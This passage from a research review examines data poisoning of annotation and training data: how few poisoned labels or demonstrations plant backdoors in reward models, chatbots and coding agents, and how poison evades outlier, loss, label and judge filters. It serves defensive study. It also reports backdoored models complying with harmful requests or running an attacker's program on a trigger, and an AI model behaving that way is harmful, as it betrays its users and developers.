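Colluding annotators can also learn to recognise random gold questions, as Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. In the experiment, the overall quality of these annotators' work rose, which is not a bad outcome for a requester worried about carelessness. But gold questions that annotators can recognise give no protection against someone who deliberately answers the other questions wrongly.

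### What more labels per item bought

Chen and colleagues' experiment also provides the clearest comparison of different levels of redundancy. In one test they added five attackers to each data set and let each of them label up to half of the items, which comes to as many as two and a half hostile labels per item. The honest annotators were about equally accurate on all four data sets, but the number of honest labels per item ranged from 3 to 20. The researchers counted how many correct answers became wrong, averaged over the aggregation methods under attack:

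| Task | Honest labels per item | Average honest accuracy | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings match? | 3 | 79% | 55% |
| Which event came first? | 10 | 84% | 26% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 84% | 41% |
| Is a tweet positive? | 20 | 80% | 11% |

Damage was smaller in tasks with more redundancy, but it differed by 15 percentage points between the two tasks with ten labels, so other factors matter too. One is likely how strongly honest errors cluster on hard items, where the vote is close.

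On the product pairs, an honest annotator labelled 142 items on average, while each of the five attackers could label more than 4,000. Together, the attackers could contribute over 20,000 labels to a data set that had about 25,000. A requester could have prevented most of this by limiting how many items each person could label.

Miao and colleagues kept their attackers to an ordinary workload in their main tests, and 20 labels per item then gave strong protection. Three attackers could together label up to about 700 of the 1,000 tweets, yet they changed about 2% of the answers or fewer. Even when attackers made up 27% of annotators, the share of changed answers on the tweets stayed at about 2% or below, while on the smiles it approached 50%. On the product pairs, attackers making up 3% of annotators also changed about 2% of the answers or fewer, although each pair had only three honest labels.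 That figure is low partly because the six attackers, with an average workload, could label only about a tenth of the pairs and could not directly change the rest.

In the synthetic data of Tahmasebian and colleagues, with attackers making up 20% of annotators, accuracy also rose with the number of answers per item. The number of items each annotator labelled made no significant difference. Fully informed attackers still lowered accuracy fairly quickly on the tweets too, so 20 labels per item are not enough by themselves to be safe. Redundancy raises the number of false votes an attacker needs, as in the earlier three-vote calculation. It is also expensive, since 20 labels for each of 100,000 comparisons would mean two million judgments. Preference data seldom gets anything like that many.

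### Ratings on a scale

When annotators give a number instead of making a choice, such as rating how helpful an answer is out of ten, an attacker can move the result a little without winning a vote. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three data sets. One contains 700 short texts, each rated for emotion by ten people on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers combined the ratings using two weighting methods. One of these, CRH, resembles Dawid–Skene. CRH averages the ratings, gives more weight to people whose ratings are close to the average, and repeats.

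When 10% of annotators were malicious, the mean squared error on the targeted texts reached 93.69 under CRH. The square root is 9.7, so the typical shift was about ten points on a scale from −100 to 100. At this level each targeted text had one malicious rating and ten honest ones, and a single extreme rating can move an average of eleven by roughly ten points. When 20% of annotators were malicious, most of the attackers again received better reliability scores than honest annotators.

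Fang and colleagues then tried two defences. In the first, the requester sorts an item's ratings by size, splits them into four or five groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. Extreme ratings end up in the outer groups, where they have little effect on the median. The second defence removes the annotators whose absence would change the results most. It reduced the error further, but it requires the requester to know that an attack is under way and how many attackers there are, which a requester may not know. Both defences worked less well as the number of attackers grew. With 30% of annotators malicious, the median method still left a squared error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts, which corresponds to an error of nearly four degrees.

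None of these experiments trains a model on the combined labels, so it is unclear whether a difference of ten points or four degrees would matter in practice. A reward model might smooth out a small shift in ratings on one subject, or it might learn exactly that shift. The items also have answers that the researchers can treat as right, unlike the earlier question of whether to mention faith to a bereaved user. On questions like that one, weighting annotators by reliability would reduce the influence of honest minorities as well as that of attackers.

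The simulations also make attacks easier in ways unrelated to aggregation. The simulated annotators don't have to pass an entry test, face no reviewer and leave no record of clicks or working hours. Creating another one takes no money or effort. The results therefore describe how aggregation performs when it is the only check.

### Aggregation built for attackers

Theorists have designed methods with guarantees against adversaries. These guarantees are easier to assess than a run of experiments because their assumptions are explicit. The simplest method, familiar from judged sports, discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, where k is the maximum number of adversaries on the panel. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) assume that the adversaries know the truth and everyone else's reports, and may collude. Guo and Kong prove that, for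 yes-or-no reports and one common measure of error, no other rule has a better worst case as long as the adversaries' share of the panel stays below a certain limit.

This rule ignores annotators' track records, so a poisoner gains nothing from months of careful work. For the same reason, it gives no extra weight to more accurate annotators. The proof also assumes that all honest members are equally accurate, and the organiser has to choose k. The worst-case loss depends on the adversaries' share of the panel, not its size, so enlarging the panel helps only if the share of adversaries is lower among the new members than among the existing ones.

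Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, keep the reliability scores and try to protect them. They estimate each annotator's skill from how often pairs of annotators agree, and at every step of the calculation they throw out the most extreme values, because a single corrupted entry could otherwise upset the whole estimate. If the requester assigns work at random, the method can recover the honest annotators' skills while the share of adversaries stays below about

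$$\frac{1}{2\ln(\ln n)}$$

where n is the number of annotators. The limit shrinks as the crowd grows, but so slowly that with ten billion annotators, more than the population of the Earth, it is still about 16%. An earlier algorithm could cope with nearly half, Ma and Olshevsky note, but it needed nearly everyone to label nearly everything.

They added corrupted annotators to 17 public data sets and tested the method on them. It made the fewest errors on 16 of the sets, and on some large ones it was the only method that still worked when about half the annotators were corrupt. The exception was a set on which the honest annotators seemed unreliable, which fits the earlier argument that honest error makes attackers harder to detect. Other methods did better on some of the original data sets, with no attackers added, so a requester who adopts this one may get less accurate labels when there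 is no attack.

For a targeted poisoner, the theorem's assumptions and limits matter more than the 16%. The theorem assumes that each honest annotator is equally accurate on every item and errs independently of the others. It guarantees correct scores only for honest annotators and does not determine an adversary's score, yet the final vote still weights each label by its annotator's score. The attack strategies that Ma and Olshevsky list, such as always answering wrongly, answering at random or copying one another, all spread errors across the work, and none involves labelling honestly on everything except one subject.

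Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, make the strongest claim, that their method can work even if most annotators are malicious. People rate the quality of items that others produced, much as reviewers of demonstrations do, and the requester wants to find the best items. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they form one large group with similar rankings. If at least a fifth of the raters are reliable, at most five separate groups can be as large as theirs. The requester then rates a small random sample of items and picks the group whose rankings best fit those ratings.

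Those personal ratings are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. Without them, a larger group of colluders could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but with the items shuffled, and the data would not reveal which group was reliable. The method needs no gold questions prepared in advance and works even if malicious raters collude freely. It assumes that reliable raters err independently of one another, that they broadly share the requester's view of quality, and that the requester assigns items at random.

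The guarantee is that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, where quality runs from 0 to 1. For equal numbers of raters and items, if α now stands for the reliable share of raters and β for the share of items the requester wants to keep, the work per rater has to be of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\varepsilon^4}$$

Surprisingly, the number of ratings needed from each person does not grow with the size of the project, but it is still large. With 90% of raters reliable, half of the items to be kept and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 27,000 ratings per person, not counting an unspecified constant in the theorem. On the same basis, the requester needs to provide only around 600. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary.

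The ε is also an average over everything the requester keeps. If a poisoner got false demonstrations about one company past the reviewers, and these made up 0.4% of the selection, the selection's average quality would fall by at most 0.004, far inside a tolerance of 0.1. The requester could apply the method to that company's items alone, so that the average covered only the items at risk. But if there were 400 such items, nobody could supply 27,000 ratings of them, so the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

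## Training experiments with random and deliberate errors

The simulations above only produce combined labels. To find out how wrong labels affect a model, researchers have to train one on them. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, which researchers can easily test for by adding the trigger and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Some researchers report the amount of poison as a share of the data, others as a number of items. On a project with 200 equally busy annotators, one person labels 0.5% of the data and ten people label 5%. A developer can't tell from either percentage whether the same person would be as dangerous on a project ten times the size.

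### The same number of errors, random or chosen

The AI developer Anthropic has published comparisons in which annotators wrote prompts to draw out harmful behaviour, read two answers from a model and picked the less harmful one. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, trained reward models on about 42,500 of these comparisons. With the labels unaltered, a reward model matched the annotators' choices on about three quarters of the comparisons it had not seen, on a par with the best results for this data. The mismatches on the other quarter come from some mixture of annotators' slips, honest disagreement and the model's own mistakes. Yet Anthropic had trained a working assistant on these comparisons, so the method evidently tolerates a good deal of ordinary error.

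Suppose careless annotators get another 212 labels wrong, or 0.5% of the total. If those errors fall at random, then by the 1/(1−2η)² formula they have the same effect as losing about 2% of the data, whatever the rate of honest mistakes was before. Roughly 860 more comparisons would make up for them.

Rando and Tramèr deliberately corrupted the same number of labels. In these 212 comparisons, the prompt contained a trigger word and the label favoured the more harmful answer. On test prompts with the trigger, the reward model's accuracy fell from 75% to 44%, meaning it usually scored the more harmful answer higher. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy held up even when the researchers corrupted 10% of the data, so a developer's usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

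Random errors do less damage partly because they cancel out. When annotators compare two answers and one mentions a certain company, honest annotators may have no overall preference about the mention. If so, and 212 of those labels flip at random, about half of the flips favour the company and half go against it. The surplus on one side is typically about 15, the square root of 212. A poisoner's 212 flips all favour the same side. The contrast is greater with a trigger word. Honest annotators have no reason to type it, so the model learns nothing about it from either their mistakes or their correct labels. Honest work can dilute the poison only if honest people label the same kind of item.

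Corrupting randomly chosen conversations worked about as well as corrupting those with the most harmful answers or those on a single topic such as murder. Careful selection helped in the attack by Wang and colleagues described earlier, but they were trying to change answers in general and had to find the labels that would do so. A trigger seems to make that search unnecessary, because it links the false labels to one another whatever their topic.

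### What reinforcement learning dilutes

Rando and Tramèr had to mislabel around 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons, for the backdoor to reach the finished language model. That is ten times as many as they needed to corrupt the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can no longer supply or label answers. The language model has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt by itself before the reward model can reward it, and this stage includes few such prompts if the attacker wrote only a few.

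This is good evidence that preference data is harder to exploit than the reward-model result suggests, but how much harder depends on the setup. The experiment assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. A developer who used fresh prompts would probably never show the model the trigger, which should make the attack harder. But fewer false labels were enough when the developer trained for more passes over the data, or when the attacker confined the poison to one harmful topic, as a targeted poisoner would do anyway.

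The attack also relies on Anthropic having had one person write each prompt and rank the answers, with no second opinion. On many projects, annotators only choose between answers to prompts that someone else wrote, so they cannot insert a trigger. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker of this kind, who can reverse existing labels but add nothing, and who wants to raise or lower the reward model's scores for particular outcomes. It tests the attack on simulated robots, Atari games, recommendations and the safety training of a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

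In many cases the attack succeeded nearly every time with between 1% and 10% of the labels flipped. In the most extreme case, the language model's safety training, 0.3% was enough. That would be about 130 comparisons in a data set the size of Rando and Tramèr's. Flipping the labels also markedly affected the model after reinforcement learning, so that stage does not reliably protect against flipped labels.

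Those 130 would have to be chosen carefully, however. In the strongest version of the attack by Wu and colleagues, the attacker sees the entire data set and picks the labels most worth reversing. They also tested attackers who see only part of it, and found that simple ways of picking labels often did as well as mathematically optimised ones. An attacker therefore needs little expertise, but getting access may be an obstacle, as with the attack by Wang and colleagues.

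In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) studied how few flipped labels an attacker needs to achieve a given effect. A reward model typically scores an answer with a weighted sum of features that a language model computes. The weights are learned in training and depend on the labels' combined effect on those features. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips have the same combined effect, and an attacker needs only the smallest set. A published attack may therefore use more flips than it needs. Kusaka and colleagues confirmed in experiments that far fewer flips can be enough, especially when there are few features relative to comparisons.

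Their theory also shows that an attacker must flip more labels to steer a reward model with more features to the same target. It gives a lower bound on the number of flips needed, which a developer could use to judge how many labels to entrust to an outsider. However, the main results apply only when the features are fixed. When training adjusts the features too, the attack's success can depend on where training starts. The attacker in the theory also sees the whole labelled data set, as the strongest attacker does in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

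### Poisoned documents and demonstrations

Using PoisonBench, a test suite they released in 2024, Fu and colleagues also found that attacks on preference learning are feasible, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. That paper, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, points out that such studies often report only the poisoned percentage and do not vary the amount of clean data. Reporting only a percentage suggests that a larger data set is safer, because one person's contribution is a smaller share of it. Souly and colleagues tested whether larger data sets are in fact safer.

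They began with pretraining, a language model's initial training. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They intended to create a crude backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs with half or double the usual amount of text.

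The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 indicates visibly damaged writing, and training on 250 or 500 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which is about a sixth of the 0.001% in Vassilev's slides for NIST. More importantly, the share hardly affected whether the attack worked.

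Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched about equally often, regardless of how much clean text came between those samples. This is probably because, as with the reward model, clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the poison. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn something.

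Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, so these attackers are people who publish web pages. Annotators come in at the fine-tuning stage, where the attack needed fewer poisoned examples. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service, again to make it switch to German after a trigger. The switch worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest data set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

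The other fine-tuning experiment was closer to a real safety problem. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. It refused all of them without the trigger and behaved safely on 93% when a similar but wrong trigger followed. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama on this task. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

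Adding clean data helped slightly. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to the two sets of fine-tuning results, and under both, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by fewer than ten. They warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The developer's settings had a larger effect. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each example moves the model. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples, out of 1,000 in total, needed to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90.

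Ordinary quality tests did not reveal the poisoning. Souly and colleagues gave 100 easy science questions to the original Llama model, a version fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples, and a version fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. The original scored 95%, the poisoned version 75% and the clean version 50%. Both fine-tuned versions lost some points for answering in the wrong format, and the clean one probably scored lower because its training data was less varied. A developer choosing between them on this test would have picked the poisoned one. The poisoned version also seemed more cautious, refusing 39% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 29% for the clean version.

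Souly and colleagues say that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom adversaries could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning the web. Their own experiments don't test it, because they put the poisoned examples straight into the training file. The results show how many poisoned examples are enough for an attack to work, but not how a contractor would get them accepted.

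### Whether later training removes the poison

Models usually go through several stages of training, and clean data in the later stages could undo earlier damage. Souly and colleagues found some support for this. After they taught Pythia to switch languages, more training on clean text slowly reduced how often it did so. When they put all the poisoned examples first in the Llama experiment, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero by the time the model had trained on 100,000 clean examples.

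A developer cannot rely on that order. Annotators on the same project work at the same time, and if the developer shuffles their output, clean examples fall between the poisoned ones as well as after them. Poisoning was most effective in these experiments when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, which Souly and colleagues also consider the most plausible arrangement.

Training that directly opposed the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo examples of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred examples reduced the rate of language switching to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to survive similar training. But developers can only give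 corrective examples for behaviour they have thought of. They may never train against a poisoner's attempt to make a model favour one company.

Other evidence on safety training is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which planted backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. They also cite pretraining experiments in which backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not survive.

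Work has since moved from chatbots to agents, which run commands and edit files. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then put them through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The trigger was a folder name that included a company's name, and the backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. For the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models almost never ran the program.

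This backdoor probably survived the later stages because nothing in them involved the trigger. The reported success rates are higher than the rate per attempt, however, because Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the agent runs the program at least once in 32 attempts. That measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users. With a rarer trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, the success rate after all the stages was only 10.5%.

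The attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. At 0.1%, the text contained about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues reduced this to 2,500 in a single run with the rarer trigger, success fell from 20% to 1.4%. "Near-constant" in the title of Souly and colleagues' paper means that the number needed changes little as the data grows, not that 250 documents can teach a model any behaviour. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may take more.

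Hu and colleagues treat the data for the later stages as safe because developers usually curate it privately. A developer who buys that data from contractors needs to check this assumption. In *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned data sets and models at this stage can cause coding agents to run malicious code. Three of the people who wrote the post also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with two open models of 4 and 9 billion parameters.

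In that experiment, the attacker fine-tunes a coding model on about 2,400 clean examples plus poisoned ones and publishes it for others to download. With 600 poisoned examples, the attack nearly always worked on tasks like those in training, but only 33% to 63% of the time in unfamiliar software projects. With 1,200, it worked 84% to 95% of the time in those projects. The fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have exposed the attack. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks repaired much of that loss, and on one test the smaller model scored 35.6%, above the original's 31.0%. The backdoor's success rate in that model barely changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2%.

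Reinforcement learning thus weakened Rando and Tramèr's attack but not the one by Syros and colleagues, probably because the poisoned demonstrations in the second attack train the language model directly, unlike the poisoned preference labels in the first. Later reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks does not penalize the behavior learned from poisoned demonstrations, because the trigger does not appear in those tasks.

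Retraining a model specifically to remove a backdoor may not work either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after defensive fine-tuning, an agent's backdoor disappeared, weakened, survived intact or led to a different action, with all four outcomes occurring at comparable rates. Complete decontamination reliably stopped the harmful action, although the agent sometimes still recognised the trigger.

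### How many items one person controls

Most of these attackers have more power than an annotator. They can put items into the data at will, and Syros and colleagues' attacker runs all of the training. An annotator has a limited workload and has to keep passing the checks. If a project allows each person 500 items, a reckless poisoner might corrupt all of them. A more careful one might corrupt 50, which is no worse than the 10% honest error rate in the earlier examples. The table shows how many people it would then take to supply the poison in four of the experiments.

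| Effect of the poison | Poisoned items | Share of the data | People needed at 500 each | People needed at 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo switches language | 50–90 | 0.05% to 9% | 1 | 1–2 |
| Reward model favours harmful answers | 212 | 0.5% | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful answers survive reinforcement learning | about 2,100 | about 5% | 5 | 42 |
| Coding agent obeys the attacker in unfamiliar projects | 1,200 | half as many as the clean examples | 3 | 24 |

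Only a state operation or a corrupt vendor seems likely to assemble 42 coordinated annotators. Limiting each person's workload and running ordinary accuracy checks therefore gives preference data real protection, at least against the kind of backdoor that Rando and Tramèr tested. The same measures protect demonstrations less well, because one or two people could write enough of them to poison a model without having an unusual error rate.

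Human review helps more with demonstrations than these numbers suggest, though. The poisoned examples in the fine-tuning experiments were glaring: a German answer to an English question, or a helpful reply to a dangerous request. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of the demonstrations, the chance of seeing at least one of 50 such examples is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

If the reviewer reads only 1% of the items, the chance of opening at least one poisoned item is 39%. This check does not get weaker as the project grows, as long as the reviewer keeps reading the same share. It works because the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned items, and the reviewer might open any of them.

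The calculation assumes that a reviewer who opens a poisoned example will recognise it. False preference labels are harder to recognise, and Wu and colleagues argue that even manual screening cannot identify them reliably, because a strange choice may be sincere. Some poisoned demonstrations are also hard to spot. Rando and Tramèr describe an earlier attack by Wan and colleagues (2023) that took around 100 poisoned examples to make a model respond negatively to a chosen name or phrase. An answer that is slightly unfair to one company can be fluent, polite and correct in every detail a reviewer would think to check.

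## Tests of data filters and training defences on poisoned data

Software can score every item in a data set that is too large for a reviewer to read in full. Developers already use such tools to find spam and labelling mistakes. Each tool measures a signal that bad work tends to produce: an unusual item, a poor fit to a model, a label that does not match the content, or badly written text. A poisoner can often avoid the signals that careless annotators produce unintentionally.

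### Unusual items and items that fit poorly

An outlier filter represents each item as a list of numbers and removes those far from the rest. A loss filter uses a model already trained on the data and removes the items with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicts worst. The idea is that honest items are consistent with one another, so an isolated mistake will fit badly.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters of these kinds on simple classifiers for emails and film reviews. The filters stopped every earlier attack tested, but the researchers then designed new attacks to evade them. Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on emails and from 12% to 29% on reviews. Koh and colleagues argue that outlier filters suit errors that arise independently, as careless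 ones mostly do. Coordinated items can resemble one another, so none of them looks like an outlier.

These attackers knew the clean data and the training procedure. Unlike a targeted poisoner, they tried to cause errors across all inputs. Koh and colleagues also concede that a human expert might still have found the poisoned items odd.

A loss filter can do harm when an attack has a narrow target. In the earlier example, 265 of the 400 labels on comparisons that mention one company were wrong. A model trained on those labels would tend to fit the wrong majority, so the 135 correct labels would have higher loss and the filter would delete them first.

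Wu and colleagues tested defences against the reversed preference labels described earlier. They tried two outlier filters, a loss filter, and ALIBI, a training method that randomises labels to limit the influence of any one of them. They even told the loss filter how many labels the attacker had reversed, and had it delete one and a half times that number. In the language model's safety training, one outlier filter was too slow to run on a model of that size. With 0.3% of labels reversed, the attack still succeeded nearly every time against each of the other defences. Many comparisons in that data set share the same answers, so the attacker could reverse most of the labels about one answer, leaving few correct labels to contradict the false ones.

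The defences did better on simulated robot tasks and Atari games than on the language model. ALIBI clearly weakened the attack in two of the three robot tasks. It was also the most consistent defence on Atari games, though the loss filter often came close. However, the attacks often still succeeded with 10% of the labels reversed. The language-model result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs.

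Loss filters can also fail on demonstrations. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned to make a model refuse certain requests. Deleting the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half the data at random would. The filter probably failed because the model had already learned to refuse requests in its safety training, which made the poisoned examples easy to fit.

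For preference data, a developer can also flag comparisons in which a reward model scores the option the annotator rejected higher. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two such checks on preferences between generated images. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the better check caught 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with 5% for flagging pairs at random. This attack subtly altered the images, which an annotator who only picks between answers cannot do. More generally, a reward model trained on the suspect data may have learned the poisoner's preference, and a check that uses one trained on other data will also flag honest people with unusual tastes.

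### Labels that do not match their items

Label-error detection checks each label against its item. In confident learning, a common method, the developer trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The software then flags items whose given label has a low predicted probability. This should catch a reversed label on a clear-cut item. It may not catch poisoned items with plausible labels, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out.

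Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested label checks on an attacker who, like many annotators, can change labels but not the items. The data set had 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker chose 1,500 labels to change. The resulting backdoor made the model mistake trucks for deer, or dogs for cats, whenever a faint pattern covered the picture. The researchers deleted the items that each method flagged, retrained the model and measured how often the backdoor still worked:

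| Defence | Images deleted | Trucks taken for deer | Dogs taken for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned model's internal features | 10,000 | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Confident learning | about 2,900 | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | about 2,900 | 0.2% | 24.3% |
| No attack | 0 | 0.1% | 6.1% |

The most successful check used a public image model that had never seen any of the labels. It compared each photograph's features with the average for every class and flagged photographs that fitted another class better than their own. The choice of model used to extract the features mattered more than the formula used to compare them. When Dey and Islam ran a similar check in the dog-and-cat test, it ranked a false label as more suspect than a correct one 97% of the time with the public model's features, but only 55% of the time, barely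 better than chance, with the poisoned model's. Training on the false labels had moved the mislabelled photographs into the attacker's chosen class in the poisoned model's features, so they no longer looked out of place.

A loss filter has the same problem. To catch 90% of the false labels, it would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled photographs in the truck test and 29,393 in the dog test. The comparison with class averages needed to delete 69 and 2,082, respectively.

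On the dog data, confident learning had a higher standard detection score than the alternative (0.959 against 0.951) but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. The score averages over the whole ranking of items, but a developer deletes only the items at the top. A developer therefore learns more about a filter from retraining the model than from the score.

Dog photographs are harder to protect from poisoning than truck photographs because some dogs look like cats. By one measure of similarity, an attacker could relabel 265 of the dog photographs as cats without their standing out, but none of the truck photographs as deer. Genuine ambiguity makes false labels harder to detect here, as it does in a majority vote. In this respect, preference comparisons are probably more like the dog photographs than the truck photographs.

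Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who planned around the check. In the dog test, the comparison with class averages then caught only 1.4% of the false labels, while a cruder check based on neighbouring photographs caught 58.5% of them. But avoiding detection removed most of the backdoor's strength. After the developer deleted the flagged photographs, the backdoor worked on 14% to 24% of test images, depending on which checks the attacker and developer used. Dey and Islam warn that an attacker with more freedom could do better.

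### A language model as reviewer

A language model can read every item and judge whether it is correct, on topic and safe. This works when something in the text is visibly wrong. In *Hail to the Thief*, a 2025 study of reinforcement learning shared among several participants, some participants submitted answers containing malicious text or code. A judge model read every answer, and those it flagged earned no reward. The study reports that this completely stopped both attacks. In a further test, the judge missed almost 86% of one kind of poisoned answer when it gave its verdict immediately, but only 3.75% when it first reasoned step by step. A developer who tested only immediate verdicts might wrongly conclude that judges do not work.

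Filters can miss poison that reads like good work. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a judge and three text outlier filters on poisoned demonstrations, which were ordinary, on-topic answers with no harmful content. Most settings caught none of them. The best, an outlier filter, missed more than half of the poisoned demonstrations and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.

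Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested the same kinds of filter on easy and hard cases. On a conventional backdoor data set, whose poisoned examples contained an odd trigger word, a judge and a check for unusual word frequencies each caught every poisoned example, though the judge also flagged 6% of the clean ones. A stronger judge, given a full description of two coded messages that earlier researchers had hidden in answers, found every coded answer and raised no false alarms. The team then tested similar filters on their own attack, whose examples contain no visible sign of poisoning.

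### Traits in data that looks clean

That attack builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A developer instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats, then has it continue lists of random numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats, although nothing in its training data mentions them.

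Such lists contain nothing that a filter for suspicious content could detect. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student model instead of adjusting all the model's parameters, and it was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size. Draganov and colleagues report that the effect also generally failed to pass between model families.

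*Phantom Transfer* removes that last restriction by using ordinary questions and short answers instead of numbers. The teacher was secretly instructed to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that showed the preference, then trained other models on the rest. A judge that was told which subject the attack promoted and how the attack worked still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A judge without this information flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned answers, but 7.8% of the answers in a clean data set.

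Filtering barely changed the outcome. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers when trained on the pro-Catholic data left after the informed judge's deletions, compared with 64% when the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data instead. The figure was 44% when another model had rewritten every answer. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped one of the four attacks on a smaller model, but the other three still worked.

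Unlike in ordinary human annotation, a model wrote the data in these experiments under a hidden instruction, and in the main tests every example was poisoned. The attack's success depended on the proportion of the data that was poisoned, unlike that of the backdoors discussed earlier. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One person supplying 0.5% of a project's answers would probably have little effect, but a vendor supplying a whole data set could poison as much of it as the attacker did in these tests. The results also give developers a security reason to enforce rules against pasting in chatbot answers, since those answers might carry traits that reviewers cannot see. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern that the software missed.

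### Training that limits what poison can do

Some defences do not need to recognise poison at all. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Split the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the item itself.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give every new question to all the models and return the most common answer.

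An added item goes into one part and can affect only the model trained on that part. In the worst case, the model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the votes for these two answers, then k poisoned items cannot have changed the result as long as

$$V_1 - V_2 > 2k$$

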